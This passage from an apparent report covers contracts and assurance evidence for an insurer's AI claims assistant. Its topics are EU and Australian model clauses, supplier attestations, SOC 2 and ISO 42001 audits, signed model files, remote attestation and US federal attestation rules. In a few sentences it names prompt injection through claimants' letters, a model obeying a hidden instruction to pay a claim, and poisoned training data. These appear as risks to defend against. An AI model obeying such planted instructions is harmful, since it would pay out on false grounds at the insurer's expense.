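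**Audits.** The insurer may want to inspect the work behind the evidence it receives. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) let a public buyer audit its supplier once a year and in connection with any substantial change to the system. The buyer can interview staff, visit premises and use an independent auditor. The buyer pays for the audit, including a reasonable fee to the supplier, but owes the supplier no fee if the audit finds that the supplier has failed in its duties. If the supplier does not fix the defects by a reasonable deadline, it is automatically in default. Similar terms would be useful in the insurer's contract with the software company. A model company with thousands of indirect customers is unlikely to admit all their auditors, so the insurer may have to accept a report from one independent auditor.

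The software company may lose a model if the model company retires it, cuts off access or goes out of business. A government can also make a model unusable at short notice. The Digital Transformation Agency's *AI Contract Template (Cloud version)*, written for Australian government buyers, requires sellers to keep products from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek out of their whole supply chain. A seller that discovers any banned AI system must tell the buyer and remove the system from use.

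The insurer's contract should therefore cover sudden loss of the model as well as planned retirement. In addition to the insurer's plan for settling claims by hand, the software company could keep a second model tested and ready. Some software contracts use escrow, in which a third party holds the source code and releases it to the customer if the supplier fails. Escrow would give the insurer the software company's code for the claims assistant but not the hosted model, and the code can't assess claims without a model.

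Some duties will remain unassigned because no party can or will perform them. The parties should list these openly. An entry might record that the model company refuses to identify its training data, that the software company has lowered the payment limit as a result, and that a named manager at the insurer has accepted the remaining risk for one year. The agreement also needs a rule for duties that everyone forgot. If it assigns them all to the software company, that company may become responsible for things it can't control. It is fairer to assign each duty to the party that controls the relevant component, though the model company would have to accept this rule in its own contract.

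### Published model clauses

Governments have published standard clauses for buying AI, which private companies can adapt. The European Commission's *Updated EU AI model contractual clauses* includes a February 2025 set of clauses for high-risk AI, a lighter version for other AI, and a commentary. The high-risk clauses form a schedule to a wider contract. They are a working document, not the Commission's official position.

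Australia published a set of AI clauses in March 2025. *DTA exploring AI use in tender evaluations* (Pollock, 2025) reports that the government released a contract template that builds on them in October. The template is a complete contract for AI that a seller provides as a cloud service. It has one set of AI clauses for ready-made products that the buyer refines itself, and another for products that the seller builds or adapts.

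| Point | EU high-risk clauses | Australian cloud template |
|---|---|---|
| Division of tasks | The supplier has most duties, and the parties fill in the security measures | The seller has most duties, but fewer if the buyer refines the product |
| Model changes | The supplier updates its documents after a substantial modification | The seller needs approval for a change that would breach the buyer's requirements for the model |
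| Incident notice | The supplier must have reporting procedures, but no fixed deadline for telling the buyer | The seller must report AI incidents, AI hazards and security incidents immediately |
| Vulnerability reports | No specific clause | An optional clause covers flaws in open-source code |
| Audits | Once a year and in connection with a substantial modification | Audit clauses, plus reviews of the supply chain at any time |
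| Withdrawal of the model | No specific clause | The buyer can end the contract if it rejects a proposed change of model, and there is a clause on transition |
| The supplier's own suppliers | The supplier describes third-party models and the contract terms for them | The seller answers for its whole supply chain and must drop a supplier if the buyer requires it after a review |
| Duties nobody accepts | No specific clause | The seller keeps all its obligations whatever its suppliers do, but there is no list of unassigned duties |

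The EU clauses leave most of the security detail to the parties. The supplier must achieve an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity and carry out the measures listed in Annex H. The parties have to write that list themselves, though the annex suggests defences against data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components and misleading inputs. The insurer could put its responsibility matrix in the annex and use the audit clause to check the work. However, the annex describes measures that the supplier must take, so the software company, as supplier, would be committing to the model company's tasks as well as its own.

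The EU clauses are also poorly suited to hosted models in two places. The supplier must ensure that all data used to develop the system meets certain standards, and a drafting note explains that this clause assumes the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. A software company that rents a model has never seen most of that data. The parties should limit the clause to data that the software company adds and deal with the rest separately.

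The rule on changes is also a problem. The supplier has to reassess the system if the supplier itself substantially modifies it, so when the model company replaces a hosted model, the software company could argue that it has modified nothing. The software company would still have to keep the system in line with the contract, but the insurer might learn of the change only after something went wrong.

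Sanchez-Graells, in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement*, called the 2025 update "really minor" and found that the commentary gives little help with fitting the clauses into a wider contract. This is a serious weakness because the document contains only part of a contract. An insurer that borrowed the clauses would need to write many of the supporting terms itself.

The Australian template handles the underlying model much better. The seller may use only a model that the buyer has named or approved. The buyer also sets requirements for the model, including its country of origin, its ownership and where it stores and processes data. A new version could meet these requirements and still assess claims differently, so the insurer would do better to name a dated version and add its test scores to the requirements.

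The seller must also provide a "circuit-breaker" that lets the buyer stop the system immediately. For ready-made products, the seller must stop the system as soon as it learns of an AI incident or hazard. A broad definition of "hazard" in the contract could cause trouble here, since every assistant that reads letters has some weakness to prompt injection. The clauses for adapted products are more flexible because the automatic stop is optional and the seller must consult the buyer if stopping would cause greater irreversible harm.

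Buyers need to check the template's cross-references. In the set of clauses for ready-made products, the clause on approving a model refers to requests under clause 44.3, which belongs to the other set. Under the template, buyers delete the set they don't use, so the approval clause for a ready-made product would refer to a deleted clause.

Under the Australian terms, the buyer can investigate the supply chain at any time and ask for details of the seller's contracts with others. The seller must take steps against cyberattacks on its own and its subcontractors' systems, and report any attack that may affect the product. After a review, the buyer can require the seller to stop using a particular supplier. But if the claims assistant works with only one model, making the seller drop the model company would also shut down the assistant.

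Hogan Lovells' *Australia's Model Clauses provide framework for AI procurement* recommends the March 2025 clauses as a guide for private companies too. A private insurer may find it harder to obtain the same terms. For example, the Australian template cancels any conditions that a user has to click to accept, but a software company may offer the insurer only its standard conditions.

Both sets of clauses are for a buyer and its direct supplier, so neither provides the missing contract with the model company. The EU may eventually publish terms for the earlier part of the chain, since the AI Act allows its AI Office to recommend voluntary template terms between providers of high-risk AI systems and their suppliers. Schnurr sees these as a way to reduce uncertainty about what suppliers must share. If a system is high-risk, the terms could give a software company standard requests to make of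 a model company, but the insurer would still need its own contract to benefit from the answers.

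## What does an attestation prove?

Two model companies could sell models that perform equally well, even though one spent months checking its training data and restricting access to its weights and the other did neither. Customers can't tell which company did this work by using the models. The insurer can test how the claims assistant handles a hostile letter, but not whether an engineer at the model company could steal a copy of the weights. For duties like these, it has to rely on an attestation, in which a supplier states, with or without evidence, that it has followed the agreed practices.

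Attestations also affect competition between suppliers. Security costs money, so a careful supplier has to charge more than a careless one or accept a lower profit. In Federal News Network's *CMMC early adopter program to further spur vendor cyber actions*, Kelly Fletcher, a senior technology official at the US Defense Department, describes military contractors that meet the security terms of their contracts competing against others that don't. If buyers can't tell which is which, they will tend to choose the cheaper one.

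The parties can choose among a signed statement, an assessment by an outside auditor, and evidence that a machine can check. Each is generally stronger than the one before, but machine-checked evidence covers the fewest duties. A program can confirm that nobody has altered a file, but not that the software company's staff take vulnerability reports seriously. The contract should define "attestation", because CoSAI uses the word only for statements by third parties.

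### Signed statements

The easiest attestation to produce is a signed statement, a letter in which a manager at the supplier states that the company performs certain tasks. The letter can cover any duty, including those that leave little technical trace, but it proves only that someone was willing to sign it. It still has some value because a false statement can expose the supplier to a claim for breach of contract or fraud. The US government required software suppliers to sign an attestation form of this kind, but has since withdrawn the requirement.

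How much an attestation proves depends heavily on its wording. If the model company writes that it "takes appropriate measures to protect its weights", almost nothing could prove it wrong. It could instead write that 12 named employees can use the weights of a particular model, that its systems record each access, and that one backup server does not yet meet this standard. An auditor could check each of those points, and the insurer would know about the backup server. The statement also needs a date and a model version, since a letter from January can't cover a model the company trained in June.

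A standard questionnaire saves a supplier from answering different questions for every customer. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix v1* (2025) includes one, the AI-CAIQ, about how a company carries out the matrix's controls. A company can answer it about its own service or use it to assess a supplier. The instructions explain how to record who owns each control and what evidence exists. The insurer should read the ownership answers closely, because they may show that the software company has left a control to the insurer.

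The Cloud Security Alliance's *Demonstrate Trusted AI Security with STAR for AI* describes how companies can publish their answers. At Level 1 of the STAR for AI programme, a company puts its completed AI-CAIQ in a public registry without an outside audit. It can also submit the answers to an automated service called Valid-AI-ted, which scores them and suggests improvements. A good enough submission earns a badge. When the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched the service for cloud companies, it said that a large language model checks the quality of the answers.

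A service that scores a supplier's questionnaire can catch answers that are vague or address the wrong question. But it does not inspect the supplier's computers, so a detailed false answer might score better than a brief honest one. An insurer that sees the service's badge should treat the answers as the supplier's own statement.

### The accuracy of self-assessment

The best evidence on self-assessment comes from US defence contractors. Those that handle certain sensitive government information must meet the 110 security requirements in NIST SP 800-171, and many assess themselves. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for most missing requirements, depending on their importance, so its score can fall below zero. In its assessment method, DoD (2020) gives self-assessments a confidence level of "Low" because contractors generate the scores themselves.

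The department's contract management agency also assessed contractors itself. It carried out about 300 assessments from 2019 onwards and found that only about 25% of the companies met all 110 requirements, according to Federal News Network. John Ellis, who led the agency's software division, said the scores in the department's database suggested the opposite, because so many were very high. He worried that companies weren't doing what they claimed, and that the scores gave both them and the government a false sense of security.

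A buyer who relied on the scores would have had a much better impression of contractors' security than the assessors did. But these figures don't show that three-quarters of contractors had terrible security, because a company that met 109 requirements and missed one would still count as non-compliant. The 300 companies may also have differed from the roughly 20,000 in the database.

The department's Office of Inspector General (DoD OIG) found similar problems in five audits of 29 contractors, published between 2018 and 2023 and summarized in *Common Cybersecurity Weaknesses Related to the Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information* (2023). Contractors had to attest that they met the requirements or would meet them, but the auditors consistently found that contracting officials had no process for checking. In four of the audits, contractors had failed to enforce multi-factor authentication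 or strong passwords, and in three they had failed to produce and review reports of system activity.

Those failures are easy to find. Anyone who logs in can see whether a system asks for a second proof of identity, so the contractors can't simply have misjudged a difficult technical question. One of the five audits, from 2020, was about protecting military AI data and technology. It covered only two contractors but produced 14 recommendations about security weaknesses.

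Contractors themselves seem to have doubts, according to more recent figures. Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026) reports a survey of 302 contractors in May 2026. The average self-assessed score rose from 33 to 51 in a year, while the share of contractors who were very or extremely confident in their score's accuracy fell from 89% to 65%. CyberSheath, which published the survey, sells compliance services to defence contractors and benefits if they doubt their own assessments.

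CyberSheath's surveys found a negative average score every year until 2025, which is hard to reconcile with the very high scores Ellis saw in the official database. The surveys and the database may cover different companies. Contractors also have more reason to impress the department that awards their contracts than to impress a company conducting a survey.

An insurer should be careful about applying these results to AI suppliers. Many defence contractors are small manufacturers with little security expertise, whereas a large model company employs specialists who can assess its systems properly. But the contractors got many answers wrong even though the questions covered 110 fixed requirements. The AI profile lets each organisation adapt or omit tasks, so a model company has more room to judge its own work generously.

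### Outside auditors

An outside auditor can interview staff, examine settings and compare a supplier's records with its claims. The model company can show the auditor who has access to its weights without telling every customer. The insurer then has to trust the auditor and understand what the audit covered.

Many software companies offer customers a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accountant assesses the company's controls for security and sometimes for other matters, such as confidentiality. A Type I report covers the design of the controls on a single date. A Type II report also covers whether the controls worked over a period, often six or twelve months. To test this, the accountant might select 25 employees who left during the year and check how quickly the company closed their accounts.

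A SOC 2 report can help the parties divide responsibility because it lists the controls that the company expects its customers to operate. For example, the software company's report may assume that the insurer removes former employees' access to the assistant, and the insurer can check this against the responsibility matrix. The report may leave out the software company's suppliers. If it excludes the model company, it gives the insurer no assurance about the model's weights, even if the accountant found no faults. SOC 2's criteria are general, so a company can get a good report without any check for poisoned training data.

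ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI. To be certified, a company has to set policies, assign roles, assess risks and review its own performance, and an outside body audits this management system. The Cloud Security Alliance acknowledges that the certificate "demonstrates the management system exists" and offers its matrix as a source of additional security controls. A model company could have a well-run process for assessing risks and still decide not to scan its models for backdoors.

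STAR for AI Level 2 combines these audits with the questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Security, Trust, Assurance & Risk (STAR) Program* lists four routes, which start from ISO/IEC 42001, ISO/IEC 27001 (an older standard for managing information security), both, or SOC 2. Each route also requires an AI-CAIQ that has passed through Valid-AI-ted. The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and Zendesk, a customer service software company, as the first to reach Level 2.

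A buyer needs to find out which parts of a Level 2 listing an auditor checked. When the programme started, the Cloud Security Alliance said Level 2 consisted of an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a self-assessment, with automated scoring still to come. An auditor would then have examined the management system, but not necessarily tested the answers about individual controls. The Alliance now describes Level 2 as an independent assessment, so the insurer could ask the software company for a list of the controls the auditor tested. A registry entry may also show less than Level 2, since Anthropic and the AI company Sierra posted ISO/IEC 42001 certificates there before that level was available.

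CoSAI suggests a minimum set of evidence for each type of supplier in appendix A.7 of its framework.

| Supplier | Minimum evidence | Evidence from an outside auditor | In the insurer case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Model cards (short descriptions of a model and its limits), training data documents, bias evaluations, results of simulated attacks, a list of software components | None required | The model company |
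| Cloud or platform provider | SOC 2 Type II report, summary of a penetration test, time limits for handling incidents | SOC 2 report | Any cloud platform that runs the model |
| Provider of agent software | Documents on the agent's behaviour and on how people can override it, SOC 2 Type II report | SOC 2 report | The maker of any agent toolkit |
| Provider of a finished AI service | Whatever in the rows above applies to its own product | Depends on the product | The software company |

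The weakest requirement is for the model company, which could meet it with only documents its own staff wrote. Its customers have the least ability to check those documents, particularly when the model is hosted. The insurer should therefore ask for more than CoSAI's minimum, such as an outside audit of access to the weights.

CoSAI also calls for more evidence as an agent becomes more autonomous. If a handler approves each payment, the evidence should show that the approval step works, and someone should test every three months that staff can override the assistant. If the assistant settles ordinary claims alone, the company should test the emergency stop every month or after each deployment, and keep full records of the assistant's actions. For a fully autonomous assistant, CoSAI adds simulated attacks at least every three months. Unlike an annual certificate, these records would show the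 insurer how the product behaves in use.

### The reliability of audits

According to the Federal Register's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the US Defense Department announced its CMMC certification programme in 2019 to move away from a "self-attestation" model, which relied on contractors' own claims.

Outside assessments cost money and require enough qualified assessors. *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, GAO, cites Pentagon estimates of $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on its type. GAO also found that the Pentagon had not documented how it would handle a shortage of private assessors. In July 2026, the Pentagon suspended the planned requirement for third-party certification but kept self-assessments, according to Wakeman's *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches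 60-day ‘reform’ review* (2026).

Somebody also has to check the assessors. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* found that the department had no quality check to confirm that the assessment companies it authorised met its requirements. The audit warned that if assessors were unqualified, contracts could go to companies that lacked the necessary protection. Without that check, the department could not have known how many certificates were wrong, though the audit doesn't show that any particular one was.

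Suppliers usually choose and pay the auditor who writes their SOC 2 report, so an auditor who finds too many faults may lose business to a more lenient one. Many suppliers also use software that collects evidence and prepares documents for the audit. This reduces the work, but the software's maker may influence both the evidence and the choice of auditor.

In 2026, the anonymous DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the start-up Delve, which sells such software, gave customers invented evidence of board meetings and tests, and generated reports that audit firms then signed without proper checks. Corporate Compliance Insights describes DeepDelver as a group of former customers who drew on a leaked spreadsheet. The group alleges that 493 of the 494 SOC 2 reports it examined were nearly identical.

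Delve denies the allegations. According to IANS Research's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), Delve says that independent auditors issue the reports and are responsible for their conclusions, and that the allegedly pre-filled evidence consisted of standard templates. Honest SOC 2 reports also share a lot of standard wording, so similarity alone doesn't prove fraud. Identical test results or unusual details in reports on different companies would be much more suspicious.

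The insurer can take some precautions whether or not the allegations are true. It can look up the audit firm and ask who did the work, read the descriptions of the tests, and ask to see the evidence behind two or three of them. If the report describes an office the software company doesn't have or a product it doesn't sell, the auditor probably didn't look very closely.

### Hashes and digital signatures

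Machine-checked evidence reduces the need to trust either the supplier's memory or the auditor's diligence. The simplest example is a signed model file. If the model company publishes open weights, it can sign them as follows:

1. It computes a hash of each file. The common SHA-256 function produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters, however large the file is.
2. It lists the file names and their hashes in a separate file, called a manifest, because a large model often consists of dozens of files.
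3. It signs the manifest with a private key, a secret number that only the company should have.
4. It publishes the weights, the manifest, the signature and a public key, which can check signatures but can't create them.
5. The software company downloads everything and uses the public key to check the signature on the manifest.
6. It computes the hash of each downloaded file and compares the result with the manifest.

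Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the file's hash. The chance that an accidental change would leave the hash the same is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, which is negligible. Deliberate tampering would also change the hash unless the attacker found a weakness in the hash function.

A hash without a signature offers less protection. An attacker who takes over the download page can replace both the weights and the hash, so the two will still match. The attacker can't produce a valid signature without the model company's private key. But the software company has to get the public key from a source the attacker doesn't control, such as a certificate from an organisation that has confirmed the model company's identity.

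A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed these exact files. Someone who steals the key can therefore sign a malicious model. The model company may also have signed a poisoned model without knowing it, because signing a model doesn't involve checking its training data. An old model with a known fault will still have a valid signature, so the software company needs to check that it has the right version.

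The software company should repeat the check whenever it loads the model, since an intruder could alter the files after the download. If it fine-tunes or quantises the weights, the original signature will not match the resulting files, so it has to sign the new version itself and record which original it came from. With a hosted model, it never receives the files, so it cannot run this check.

### Provenance records and AI bills of materials

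A build provenance record describes how someone produced a file. For ordinary software, it identifies the source code, the build service that turned the code into a finished program, and the hash of the result. The build service signs the record automatically. Booth and colleagues point to Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a specification for such records. At SLSA's lowest build level, a record only has to exist. At the higher levels, the build service has to sign it and prevent programmers using the service from forging it.

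A similar record for a model could contain the hashes of the training data, the training program and the finished weights. Booth and colleagues recommend that producers track the libraries, frameworks and pipelines they use to build a model, and document the entire training process. If researchers later discovered that a public dataset contained poisoned text, the model company could search its records for the dataset's hash and tell the customers of every affected model. Without the records, it might have to rely on the memories of engineers who have since left.

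An AI bill of materials lists what went into a product, which can include the original model, the datasets, the software libraries and the version of each. The software company might list the model, the program that extracts text from claimants' letters, and the library that displays the summary. If someone finds a fault in the text extractor, the insurer can quickly check the list to see whether it is affected.

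Both kinds of record depend on the party that makes them. A signature on a bill of materials protects it from later changes, but doesn't show that the list was complete. If an engineer trained the model partly on an unregistered dataset, that dataset won't appear on the list. A build service can catch some omissions by recording every file that the training program reads, if the company can't switch the recording off.

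An outsider can check the provenance record of some ordinary programs by rebuilding the program from the same source code and comparing the hashes. This is rarely practical for a large model, because training costs too much to repeat and small differences in the order of calculations on different machines can produce different weights. The software company therefore has to trust the service that created the record, and an auditor may need to examine that service.

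### Remote attestation

Remote attestation gives the customer of a hosted model something to check while the weights stay with the host. It uses processors that can isolate a program from the rest of the machine and sign a description of it. The model company could offer it to the software company in the following way:

1. The chip's manufacturer puts a private key in each chip and certifies the matching public key.
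2. The model company starts the program that runs the model. The chip computes a hash of the program, called a measurement.
3. The program loads the weights only if their hash matches a value fixed in its code. The model company can publish this hash without revealing the weights.
4. The software company sends a new random number, so that the host can't reply with an old answer.
5. The chip signs the random number, the measurement and a public key that the isolated program has just created.
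6. The software company checks the chip's signature against the manufacturer's certificate and compares the measurement with the expected value. If both are correct, it uses the program's public key to set up an encrypted connection and sends the claimant's letter.

This could solve the problem of unannounced model changes. A new model would have a different hash, so the program would need new code and would produce a different measurement. The software company's computers could then stop sending letters until someone had tested the new version. A host also couldn't use a cheaper model to answer through this connection unless the approved program allowed it.

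The software company has to know what the expected measurement stands for. It could inspect the program's code and compute the measurement itself, but the model company may want to keep the code secret. An auditor could inspect the code instead and publish the measurement. The audit would then be more useful than an annual certificate, because customers could confirm at every connection that the host was still running the program the auditor had examined.

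A program with a correct measurement can still have faults. It might store letters insecurely, and the model might still obey a hidden instruction to pay a claim in full. The evidence covers only the program on that machine, so if the program sends letters to another computer for storage, the software company needs separate evidence about that computer. Large models run on many graphics processors at once, so those processors also have to support isolation and prove what they are running.

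Researchers have extracted secret keys from server processors after attaching equipment to the machines, and someone with such a key can sign false measurements. The host of a model or its cloud provider has physical access to the machines, so remote attestation protects better against a network intruder or a careless change than against a determined host. CoSAI expects companies that serve models to use isolated or confidential computing environments, but it doesn't ask them for remote attestation in its appendix on evidence.

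A model company could run its training program on the same kind of hardware. The chip could then sign a record linking the hashes of the training files to the hash of the finished weights. This record would be harder to forge than one from an ordinary build service. It would establish which files the company used, but someone would still have to check those files for poisoned text.

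## What has the US government required as a buyer?

The largest trial of required attestations took place in US government purchasing. From 2024 until January 2026, a software producer normally had to sign a statement about its development practices before a federal agency could use its product. The government then made the statement optional and is now drafting separate rules for AI.

### The common form

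President Biden's Executive Order 14028, of May 2021, directed NIST to write guidance on securing the software supply chain. It also directed the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make federal agencies follow that guidance, which included the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF). OMB's Memorandum M-22-18, *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (2022), allowed agencies to use software only from producers who could attest to following certain practices. The memorandum covered new software, older software after a major new version, and hosted software that changes continuously. A hosted claims assistant would have been in the last group.

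OMB gave agencies 270 days to collect statements for critical software, such as programs that control access to data, and a year for other software. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) had 120 days to write a form for all agencies, but took about 18 months. Two days before the first deadline, OMB postponed both deadlines in memorandum M-23-16, *Update to Memorandum M-22-18* (2023). CISA and OMB released the form on 11 March 2024, and agencies had until 8 June to collect completed forms for critical software and until September for other software.

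CISA's *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024) contains four main statements. Suppose a federal agency that pays compensation claims had bought the claims assistant from the software company:

| What the producer stated | Words that limit the statement | What the software company might do |
|---|---|---|
| It develops and builds the software in secure environments, with multi-factor authentication, monitoring and encryption of sensitive data | Encryption only "to the extent practicable and based on risk" | Require a second proof of identity before a programmer can change the assistant's code |
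| It uses automated tools or similar processes to keep its own code and third-party components secure | A "good-faith effort" | Scan the library that displays the summary for known faults |
| It maintains provenance for its own code and third-party components | "To the greatest extent feasible" | Record the source and version of the program that extracts text from letters |
| It checks for vulnerabilities before each release, has a process for fixing them and accepts reports from outsiders | It deals with reports "in a timely fashion" and by its own deadlines | Publish an address for reports and a deadline for answering them |

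An appendix connects these statements to 31 of the SSDF's 42 tasks, leaving out 11 that include PO.2.1, on defining roles and responsibilities. The signer also vouched for the practices only "to the best of my knowledge". Some of the statements would have been easy to disprove, such as one that programmers used multi-factor authentication, which an investigator can check. Others would have been much harder to disprove. For example, an agency that found a component of unknown origin would have had to show that the producer could feasibly have traced it.

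The chief executive or another employee with authority to bind the company signed the form. Earlier drafts accepted signatures only from the chief executive or chief operating officer. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *CISA Finalizes Secure Software Development Self-Attestation Form*, an industry coalition objected that this limit would burden large vendors, which might need separate forms for many products. A wilfully false statement on the form could be a federal crime.

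One form could cover a single product or everything the producer sold. It also covered future versions until the producer told agencies that its practices had changed. This reduced the work involved, but an agency could be relying on a form signed before the producer added an AI model to its product.

A producer could submit an outside assessment instead of a signature. The assessor needed certification from FedRAMP, the government's programme for authorising cloud services, or written approval from an agency. An agency could require an outside assessment if a product was critical enough.

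A producer that couldn't attest to a practice had to say so, describe how it was reducing the risk in the meantime, and submit a plan with dates for meeting the requirement. In 2022 OMB let each agency decide whether this was good enough. From 2023 the agency also had to ask OMB for an extension or stop using the software. OMB allowed waivers only in exceptional circumstances and for limited periods.

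### Exemptions and the AI chain

Agencies did not need an attestation form for software they had developed themselves or for anything free and publicly available. OMB reasoned that an agency cannot negotiate with the maker of a free web browser, though it still had to assess the risk of using the browser. By the same reasoning, an agency could have downloaded a free open-weight model without an attestation from the company that trained it.

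Third-party components inside a finished product were also exempt. OMB wanted the attestation from the producer of the end product, which it considered "best positioned to ensure its security". The software company would therefore have signed for the claims assistant. If the agency treated the model as a component, the model company would probably have signed nothing. If the agency had instead paid the model company for direct access to the model, the model company would have been the end product's producer and had to sign.

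OMB's reasoning works fairly well for ordinary components, which the software company can scan or replace, but not for a hosted model's weights and training data. The form predates NIST's AI profile by four months and mentions neither training data nor weights, so even if the model company had signed it, the agency would have had no direct statement about either.

### What agencies did with the forms

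CISA's *Repository for Software Attestation and Artifacts (RSAA)*, the online store for completed forms, is not open to the public, so outsiders can't count the forms in it. Mondaq's *CISA Seeks Comments on New Security Attestation for Software Procurements* reports that CISA assumed vendors to the Department of Homeland Security alone would submit 2,689 initial forms a year. CISA later estimated that the final form would take 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, which would bring the total to about 9,000 hours a year.

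The most detailed public evidence comes from an audit of one agency, the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), which insures the private pensions of about 31 million Americans. *PBGC’s Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement* (2025), by the agency's Office of Inspector General, reports that PBGC could not match its self-attestation forms to its software.

In December 2024, six months after the deadline for collecting attestations for critical software, the PBGC's inventory listed 75 pieces of such software. The auditors found 26 attestations. Officials said they were still missing attestations for 22 products, and nine others had arrived late. The auditors couldn't determine how many of the 75 items had an attestation because the inventory lacked six of the 11 details they needed, including product names, version numbers and producers. Officials said they had initially lacked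 the resources to manage the inventory.

The PBGC may therefore have been using critical software that did not meet the minimum requirements. Its auditors recommended that it ask OMB whether to seek an exception or waiver for the missing forms or stop using the software. The rule was hard to enforce because a pension insurer can't easily stop using the software that controls access to its records when a vendor hasn't returned a form. A single audit of a fairly small agency in the rule's first year doesn't show how others did, but any buyer could have trouble matching attestations to the software they cover. An insurer would have the same difficulty if it kept suppliers' attestations without recording which model version each one covers.

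Agencies also collected the forms in different ways. A planned acquisition rule would have given them a uniform procedure, but it was not ready in time, and agencies began requiring the forms without it (JD Supra, 2024). The Department of Commerce's *Procurement Memorandum 2024-08* (2024) set out interim procedures a week before the June deadline.

NASA SEWP, a purchasing programme that serves many agencies, told those agencies to file the attestation forms in CISA's repository. The Department of the Interior, on its *Secure Software Development Attestation* page, told producers to email the form to the department instead of submitting it to the repository. The Department of Energy has its own version, the *Secure Software Development Attestation Form* (2025), with a separate email address. Agencies could also add requirements to the form, although a Federal Register notice said they would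 need OMB's clearance. A producer could reuse its answers but had to keep track of where to send them.

### The reversal

Critics had questioned the value of self-attestation from the start. In Nextgov's *Agencies Shouldn’t 'Just Trust' Software Vendors' Security Assurances, IG Warns* (2022), an inspector general named Baker argued that agencies needed tests to show that security controls worked. He said inspectors general had learned this from a similar approach, which used questions to check agencies' own security. Another participant, Lipner, agreed that testing was valuable but thought too few people had the skills to assess every producer. He suggested auditing a selection of companies, so that the others would know someone might check their statements.

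President Biden adopted a similar plan in Executive Order 14144 of January 2025. Producers would send CISA machine-readable attestations with supporting evidence, and CISA would check a sample. The government could refer failed attestations to the Attorney General. President Trump removed this plan in June 2025 through Executive Order 14306. Agencies still had to collect attestations, but CISA was no longer required to verify them.

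OMB cancelled the requirement as well on 23 January 2026, when Memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), rescinded both earlier memoranda. OMB criticised their "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" and said they had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. It also said the memoranda had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had not addressed insecure hardware.

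The criticism that the process was unproven is fair, partly because the government had already dropped the checks that could have tested it. The burden is harder to judge. The estimate of just over three hours per form seems modest for a company selling software to the government, but it excludes the work of adopting the practices. The PBGC audit suggests that requesting, checking and storing the forms also burdened agencies.

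Under M-26-05, each agency head is responsible for the security of the software and hardware on the agency's network. Agencies must keep a complete inventory of both and develop their own policies for checking them. They may still use the common form, or require a producer to supply a software bill of materials on request. For a cloud service, the bill of materials should describe the live system customers use. OMB refers agencies to the SSDF "and associated appendices" for guidance but doesn't mention AI or name the AI profile.

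This approach has advantages for AI because an agency can ask for more evidence about an assistant that decides compensation claims than about a program that books meeting rooms. It can also ask about weights and training data, which the common form left out. But the agency needs staff who know what to ask, and agencies that couldn't keep track of the common form may struggle to write a better one.

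For producers, the main advantage of the common form was that one set of answers could satisfy many customers. OMB had encouraged them to write attestations covering all their products, so that any agency could use them. If the software company sold the claims assistant to ten agencies, each with its own questionnaire as long as the common form, answering them all would take over 33 hours instead of three. It would cost far more if the agencies also required different practices, such as yearly outside testing for one and running the model on the software company's own servers for another. Large vendors can absorb these costs more easily than small ones.

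Inside Government Contracts, a blog by the law firm Covington, says it is unclear how much agencies' demands will differ, or whether and how soon agencies will develop their own processes. It advises companies to watch for new requirements, take part in agencies' risk assessments and be ready to provide lists of software components. It also warns them not to neglect security because of the change, since development takes a long time and a company may not be able to add missing practices quickly when an agency asks for them.

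### The proposed AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts that other agencies can order from, has proposed a contract clause for AI. It published the first draft on 6 March 2026 and initially gave companies two weeks to comment. The draft covered AI that a contractor supplied to the government or used while performing a contract. JD Supra (2026) concluded from its wording that the draft also applied to commercial AI providers supporting the contractor.

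BDO's *Proposed GSAR 552.239-7001* describes a proposed clause that would require contractors to report cybersecurity incidents to CISA within 72 hours, allow GSA to test the AI systems, and give the government broad rights to use them for any lawful purpose. GovWin IQ's *GSA Delays Inclusion of AI Clause in Upcoming MAS Refresh* (2026) reports that GSA then extended the comment period to 3 April and postponed the clause to a later update of its contracts.

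GSA published a narrower version on 17 June. According to the law firm PilieroMazza, it applies only to GSA contracts under which a large language model will process government data, but it gives the contractors holding them more detailed and enforceable duties. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the duties as falling on prime contractors, which contract directly with the government. It also lists protections for contractors, such as an exception for trade secrets in the documents they must provide and a chance to correct a breach before the government ends the contract.

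The clause was still a proposal on 20 July 2026, when Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) reviewed it for contractors in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*. If GSA adopts it, the software company, as prime contractor, would need matching promises from the model company that processes the agency's data.

The government may be better able than a private insurer to persuade a model company to accept new terms, because it buys for many agencies at once. Agencies would weaken that advantage by making separate demands instead of using a common clause.

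Even a finished GSA clause would cover only part of what the common form covered. Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026) summarises the clause's subjects as data protection, intellectual property and the ethical development of AI. These matter to an agency that sends claimants' medical records to a model, but an agency more worried about poisoned training data or altered weights would probably need to add its own terms.

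### Defence contracts

CMMC, the Defense Department's certification programme, protects government information on contractors' computers. Its requirements depend on how sensitive the information is. At Level 1, a contractor checks itself against 15 basic safeguards. Level 2 uses the 110 requirements of NIST SP 800-171, and Level 3 adds 24 more for the most sensitive programmes. CMMC still requires self-assessments, although wider outside certification has been suspended.

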